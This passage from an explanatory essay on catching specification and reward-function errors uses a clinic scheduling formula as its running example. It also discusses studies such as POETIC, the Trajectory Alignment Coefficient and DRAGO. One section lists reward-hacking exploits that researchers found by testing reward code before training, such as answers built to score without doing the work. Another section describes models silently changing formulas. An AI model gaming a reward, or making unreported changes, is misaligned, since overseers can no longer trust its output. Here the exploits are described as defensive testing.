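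Now a language model writes the code. It silently repairs 80% of the wrong formulas, which leaves 10, but it also corrupts 1% of the 950 right ones, which adds 9.5. Suppose that reviewers now catch only 30% of the errors, because the code looks convincing or the remaining errors are harder. If r is the share of wrong formulas that the model repairs, c the share of right ones it corrupts and d the share of errors that reviewers catch, the number that slip through is:

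(1 − d) × [50 × (1 − r) + 950 × c]

| Arrangement | Errors before review | Reviewers catch | Errors that slip through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers copy the formulas | 50 | 60% | 20 |
| Model corrupts 1% of the right formulas | 19.5 | 30% | about 14 |
| Model corrupts 3% of the right formulas | 38.5 | 30% | about 27 |

The model helps if it corrupts fewer than about 2% of the correct formulas. That limit is low because correct formulas outnumber incorrect ones by 19 to 1. If reviewers still caught 60% of the errors, they would miss about 8 at a corruption rate of 1% and about 15 at 3%, so the model would help in both cases.

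More careful writers gain less from the model, and it can leave them with more errors. If only 5 of the 1,000 formulas were wrong, 2 errors would go undetected without a model. If a model repaired 80% of the wrong formulas but corrupted 1% of the correct ones, and review caught 30% of the resulting errors, about 8 would go undetected.

The measured repair rates are much less favourable than the invented 80%. With the plain prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol repaired 7.9% of wrong outputs and broke 6.6% of right ones. Those rates would leave 109 errors before review. Reviewers who caught 30% of them would miss 76, and reviewers who still caught 60% would miss more than 40. OPT-Kraken's rates for the same model would leave 35 errors before review, of which reviewers would miss about 25 at the 30% rate or 14 at the 60% rate. However, these repair rates come from difficult problems with mostly correct descriptions,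 and a clinic's reversed weights may be easier for a model to repair than a complicated production plan.

Fewer errors get past review when the model reports its changes. A model that corrupts 1% of the correct formulas makes about 50 changes, 40 good and 9.5 bad. If it reports each change, and reviewers reject 90% of the bad ones because they know where to look, about 8 errors get past review instead of 14. At a corruption rate of 3%, about 10 get past instead of 27. The estimates of 8 and 10 assume that people read the reports.

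The calculation so far covers only the programs. Suppose that whenever reviewers catch an error caused by a wrong formula, they also correct the formula on file. Without a model, they correct 30 of the 50 wrong formulas and leave 20. With a model that repairs formulas silently, they correct only 3, because the code for the 40 repaired formulas works and reviewers have no reason to check them. That leaves 47 wrong formulas on file for the next program or more literal model that reads them. If the model had reported its repairs and the writers had corrected those formulas, 7 would remain.

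## Checks that do not depend on reading for sense

Wrong formulas can stay on file for years because the people and models that read them interpret them as intended, not as written. To find them, the clinic needs a check that works even if every reader does this.

Asking someone to restate the formula still depends on reading for sense. Suppose the manager asks the receptionist what U + 5R means. If she mentally corrects it as she reads, she'll say that urgent patients count five times as much as routine ones. That is what the manager meant, so neither of them notices that the formula is backwards. A more literal colleague might say that routine patients count five times as much, which would expose the error unless the manager mentally corrected that sentence too.

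Asking a language model to check a specification has a similar weakness. Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*, point out that a model with no correct version to compare against has to find the errors from the description and the faulty specification alone. In their tests on logic problems, models reviewing their own work objected to all of the wrong specifications but also to 90.6% of the correct ones, so an objection was almost no evidence of an error.

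The checks in the table ask for something more specific than the meaning. The manager intends to minimize 5U + R.

| Check | What the manager supplies | U + 5R | 0.5U + R | 50U + R | Maximize 5U + R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute numbers | Turning away one urgent patient is as bad as turning away five routine ones | Caught | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| Rank two outcomes | Turning away 20 routine patients is better than turning away 10 of each | Caught | Caught | Missed | Caught |
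| Declare units | The urgent weight is in points per urgent patient | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Limit the values | Every weight is between 1 and 10 | Missed | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| Show the behaviour | Her reaction to tomorrow's schedule | Caught | Caught | Missed | Caught |

### Substituting numbers

The manager substitutes numbers from a case whose answer she knows into the formula. She thinks turning away one urgent patient is as bad as turning away five routine ones, so both should get the same penalty. Under 5U + R, both get 5. Under U + 5R, the urgent patient gets 1 and the five routine patients get 25. The check also catches the two wrong weights, which give unequal penalties, but it misses the mistaken "maximize" because the formula itself is right.

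If the manager tried two patients of each kind, the reversal would go unnoticed, because 5U + R and U + 5R would both give 12.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* describes a scale error that tests with English-formatted numbers would also have missed. Greek uses a point to separate thousands and a comma for decimals, the reverse of English. A scoring program read the Greek answer "114.200" as 114.2 instead of 114,200, and it would have read "3,5" as 35. Six of one model's answers to mathematics problems used the Greek thousands separator, and the program marked five of them wrong although they were right. The researchers noticed the error only when they reviewed the code to use it as a reward.

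Kim and colleagues built substitution into POETIC, their tool against reversal errors, and tried it on 200 people recruited online. Everyone solved four problems in a plain equation editor, then four more in one of these versions, with 50 people in each group:

- the plain editor again
- a table for sample values, with a message saying whether they matched the equation
- a drawing that showed each variable as a block, sized according to the equation
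- the table and the drawing together, with empty space in the blocks when the values and the equation disagreed

The combined version helped most. On problems like "1 tabletop for every 4 legs", the number of people with the right equation rose from 12 to 24 out of 50. On problems with an awkward ratio, such as four cheesecakes for every five strudels, it rose from 9 to 22. The two rounds used different questions, so some of the increase could come from easier questions. The statistical tests are better evidence because they compared groups that answered the same questions. They showed a significant benefit from sample values on both kinds of problem, and from the drawing on the awkward ratios.

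No version made a significant difference on problems like the original one about students and professors. More than half of the people using the combined version still got the harder problems wrong. People using that version averaged 171 seconds per problem, compared with 50 in the plain editor.

A mismatch between the equation and the sample values shows that at least one of them is wrong, but not which. One participant complained that the tool "forced me to write wrong answers to the question". Kim and colleagues assume that some people swapped the variables just to get the message they wanted. That would be a poor result for a teacher, but a clinic only needs the formula to be right. It would be worse if the manager changed her example to fit the formula, as one student in the earlier interviews did at first. She should write the example before the formula and set the program not to run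 until the two agree.

A follow-up two to six days later tested whether people had learned anything lasting. Only 21 of those who returned had improved in the first trial, too few for a firm answer.

### Ranking outcomes

The manager may find it easier to say which of two results is better than to give a cost for either. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned such judgements into a score for a reward function, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks pairs of outcomes, the reward function ranks the same pairs, and the score measures how well the two rankings agree:

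(P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X) × (P + Q + Y)]

P is the number of pairs on which the reward function and the person agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y is the number tied only in the person's judgment. The score runs from −1 to 1. Multiplying the reward by a positive number leaves the score unchanged, but flipping the reward's sign turns a score of 1 into −1.

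Finding a wrong weight takes a more carefully chosen pair. In an example from the paper, a safe car journey earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. These rewards rank the three outcomes sensibly, as they would if the crash earned −500. But a 90% chance of a safe journey with a 10% chance of a crash is worth 4 on average, so the reward function ranks that gamble above staying parked. Someone who would rather stay parked disagrees with the reward function on one of the six pairs, which gives a score of (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. To match their ranking, the crash would have to earn less than −90.

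The same approach would show that the weight of 50 in the clinic's 50U + R is too high. If the manager says that turning away one urgent patient is worse than turning away four routine ones but better than turning away six, the urgent weight must be between 4 and 6. The pair in the table doesn't reveal this because any urgent weight above 1 puts that pair in the right order.

Two small studies tested whether the score helps people who work with reinforcement learning. In the 2025 study, 11 practitioners chose between ready-made reward functions for the food-and-water task that many participants in Booth and colleagues' study had failed. They were 41% more successful at choosing rewards that trained a good policy when they saw the score than when they saw only the reward functions.

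In the other study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners set eight weights for a simulated spacecraft that had to land on a pad. They watched 15 pairs of video clips and saw which clip in each pair an expert preferred. They could change the weights as often as they liked and see the total reward for every clip. Six of them also saw the alignment score.

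The researchers then trained agents on the final rewards. Agents landed on the pad in 63% of attempts when the designer had seen the score and in 20% when the designer had not. The difference was statistically significant on a one-sided test, but its size is very uncertain because the groups had only six and five designers. The five without the score could still check each pair themselves, so having the information was apparently not enough without a summary. Both groups worked slowly, changing the weights an average of 44 times with the score and 50 times without it.

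A ranking can also be wrong. Participant P25 in the study by Booth and colleagues thought it was better to be hungry than thirsty, although the goal depended only on hunger. P25's ranking of those two states would therefore have confirmed the faulty reward. P25 would probably have done better comparing a whole run in which the agent ate regularly with one in which it only drank.

### Units and limits

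A unit check needs a unit for every number, including coefficients. If S is measured in students and P in professors, the 6 in the students-and-professors problem is in students per professor. Multiplying it by professors gives students, so S = 6P passes. In 6S = P, the left side is in students squared per professor and the right side is in professors, so a program can reject the equation without any information about universities.

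If the 5 in the clinic's formula has the unit "points per urgent patient", it can't multiply the number of routine patients, so the program rejects U + 5R. But if the manager writes a bare 5, or gives it the unit "points per routine patient" to match the formula, the program accepts the reversed formula. A unit check also can't distinguish 5 from 50, or "minimize" from "maximize", and it can't detect a false label. It would have accepted the Mars Climate Orbiter's pound-seconds if the program had labelled them as newton-seconds.

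Limits on values work best against numbers that are too large or too small. A rule that every weight must be between 1 and 10 rejects 0.5 and 50 but accepts the reversed formula U + 5R, whose weights are 1 and 5. Requiring the urgent weight to be at least twice the routine one would catch the reversal, but it would also block the manager who really wants U + 5R because the hospital next door sees every urgent patient. She would need a way to override the rule, preferably one that requires her to enter a reason, because an on-screen warning did not stop the employee at Mizuho.

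### Showing the behaviour

The program can show the manager tomorrow's schedule and a list of the people it turns away, rather than the formula. She would see ten urgent patients without a slot and know that something was wrong, even if she had repeatedly misread U + 5R. The same list would also expose the errors 0.5U + R and "maximize".

It would not expose the error in 50U + R, which gives the right schedule on an ordinary day. The manager would have to see a day on which the weight matters, such as the earlier example with long urgent visits, where a weight of 50 gets one urgent patient a slot and the intended weight of 5 gets none. Even then, she might prefer the schedule produced by 50 and discover that 5 was not what she wanted.

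A schedule takes seconds to produce, but training a robot can take hours or days. Muslimani and colleagues had participants judge existing clips partly because training a new agent after every change would have taken too long. But existing clips may not include the strange behaviour that a faulty reward would produce.

### Testing a reward before training

Programmers can write examples of bad behaviour by hand instead of waiting for an optimizer to find them. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* ran 28 attacks on its reward code before training began. Some were answers designed to earn points without doing the work, such as a final answer with no reasoning, or a long list of numbers that might happen to include the right one. Others were pairs of answers with a known correct order, where the reward had to score an answer that disobeyed an instruction below one that obeyed it.

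Building the tests exposed the three exploits mentioned earlier. The fluent answer without a calculation had earned full marks, so the researchers required each answer to contain an intermediate result. They did not train a model on the draft, so nobody knows how much damage the exploits would have done.

One part of the reward depended on an instruction about which language to reason in. In a pilot run, the program called the reward without that instruction, so this part scored zero every time without producing an error. The tests missed the omission because they supplied the instruction themselves. The researchers added a check that stops training from starting if the data contain no such instructions, and another at the end to confirm that some had reached the reward.

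The clinic could have the same problem even if the formula 5U + R is correct. If the booking system doesn't pass on which patients are urgent, the program counts everyone as routine. 5U + R then equals 20 for every full schedule, so the program can't use it to choose between them. Tests of the formula alone would pass, but comparing the number of urgent patients in the booking system with the number that reaches the formula would reveal the fault.

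### Fixed rules for machine-written specifications

Vaccarino and colleagues automated several such checks in a system called DRAGO. A language model turns a written problem description into a formal specification, which fixed rules then check for faults. Some rules check the specification's form, such as whether it uses only permitted terms. Others run it in extra ways to find conflicting requirements. A third kind compares it with the description and flags mismatches, such as a planning problem with five boxes in the text but four in the specification.

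The language model then rewrites the specification to remove the faults. DRAGO keeps the new version only if it runs, has fewer or less serious faults under the same rules, and passes further checks, such as whether it keeps every goal.

Vaccarino and colleagues used four models and five sets of problems to compare this with a version in which the language model looked for the faults itself.

| | Fixed rules (DRAGO) | Diagnosis by the language model |
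|---|---|---|
| Correct specifications that the repair broke | 1.3% | 11.8% |
| Wrong specifications flagged, logic problems | 95.3% | 100% |
| Correct specifications flagged, logic problems | 42.6% | 90.6% |

DRAGO's accuracy was 8.7 percentage points higher on average than with the language model's own diagnosis, and 12.9 points higher than without any repair. The rules raised many false alarms, but these did little harm because DRAGO rejected 94.6% of the rewrites that would have spoiled a correct answer to a logic problem. Adding a similar acceptance test to the language model's diagnosis raised its accuracy by only 1.1 points, so most of DRAGO's advantage came from the rules.

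If a model leaves out a constraint but the specification still runs, DRAGO can miss the omission. For most of the problems, the researchers also checked only the final answer, which can be right by luck. DRAGO's rules would probably not catch a model turning the manager's 5U + R into U + 5R, because both versions run and contain the same numbers.

### A fact from outside the text

One of the sets, a collection of planning problems called Planetarium, contained a real reversal error. A program writes the problem descriptions from correct formal specifications, but in half of the 6,172 problems about robots that paint floor tiles, the description of the grid swaps left with right and above with below. These descriptions also give the robot's name where its position should be. Nobody had noticed, because programs both wrote the descriptions and scored the answers.

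Vaccarino and colleagues' sample included 58 of these problems, and every model got all of them wrong, with or without DRAGO. The models had built the reversed grid as described. DRAGO's rules could compare a specification only with the description, which had the same error. The researchers found the fault by comparing the descriptions with the original specifications. After they corrected the descriptions, two of the models solved 52 and 49 of the 58.

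No check can tell from the formula alone whether it matches what its writer intended. Suppose one manager writes U + 5R by mistake and another, who works beside the hospital that sees urgent patients, writes it on purpose. A check that uses only the formula must give the same result for both, so it will be wrong about one of them. It also needs at least one fact about the intention that does not come from the formula.

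Tests that a language model derives from the manager's note don't provide such a fact. If the note contains U + 5R, the model may write a test that expects one routine patient to add 5 to the total, and the faulty program will pass. The manager can provide the fact by saying which patients should get tomorrow's slots before she sees any result. If she says the urgent ones, the program should reject U + 5R. The manager beside the hospital would say the routine ones, and the same check would accept her formula.
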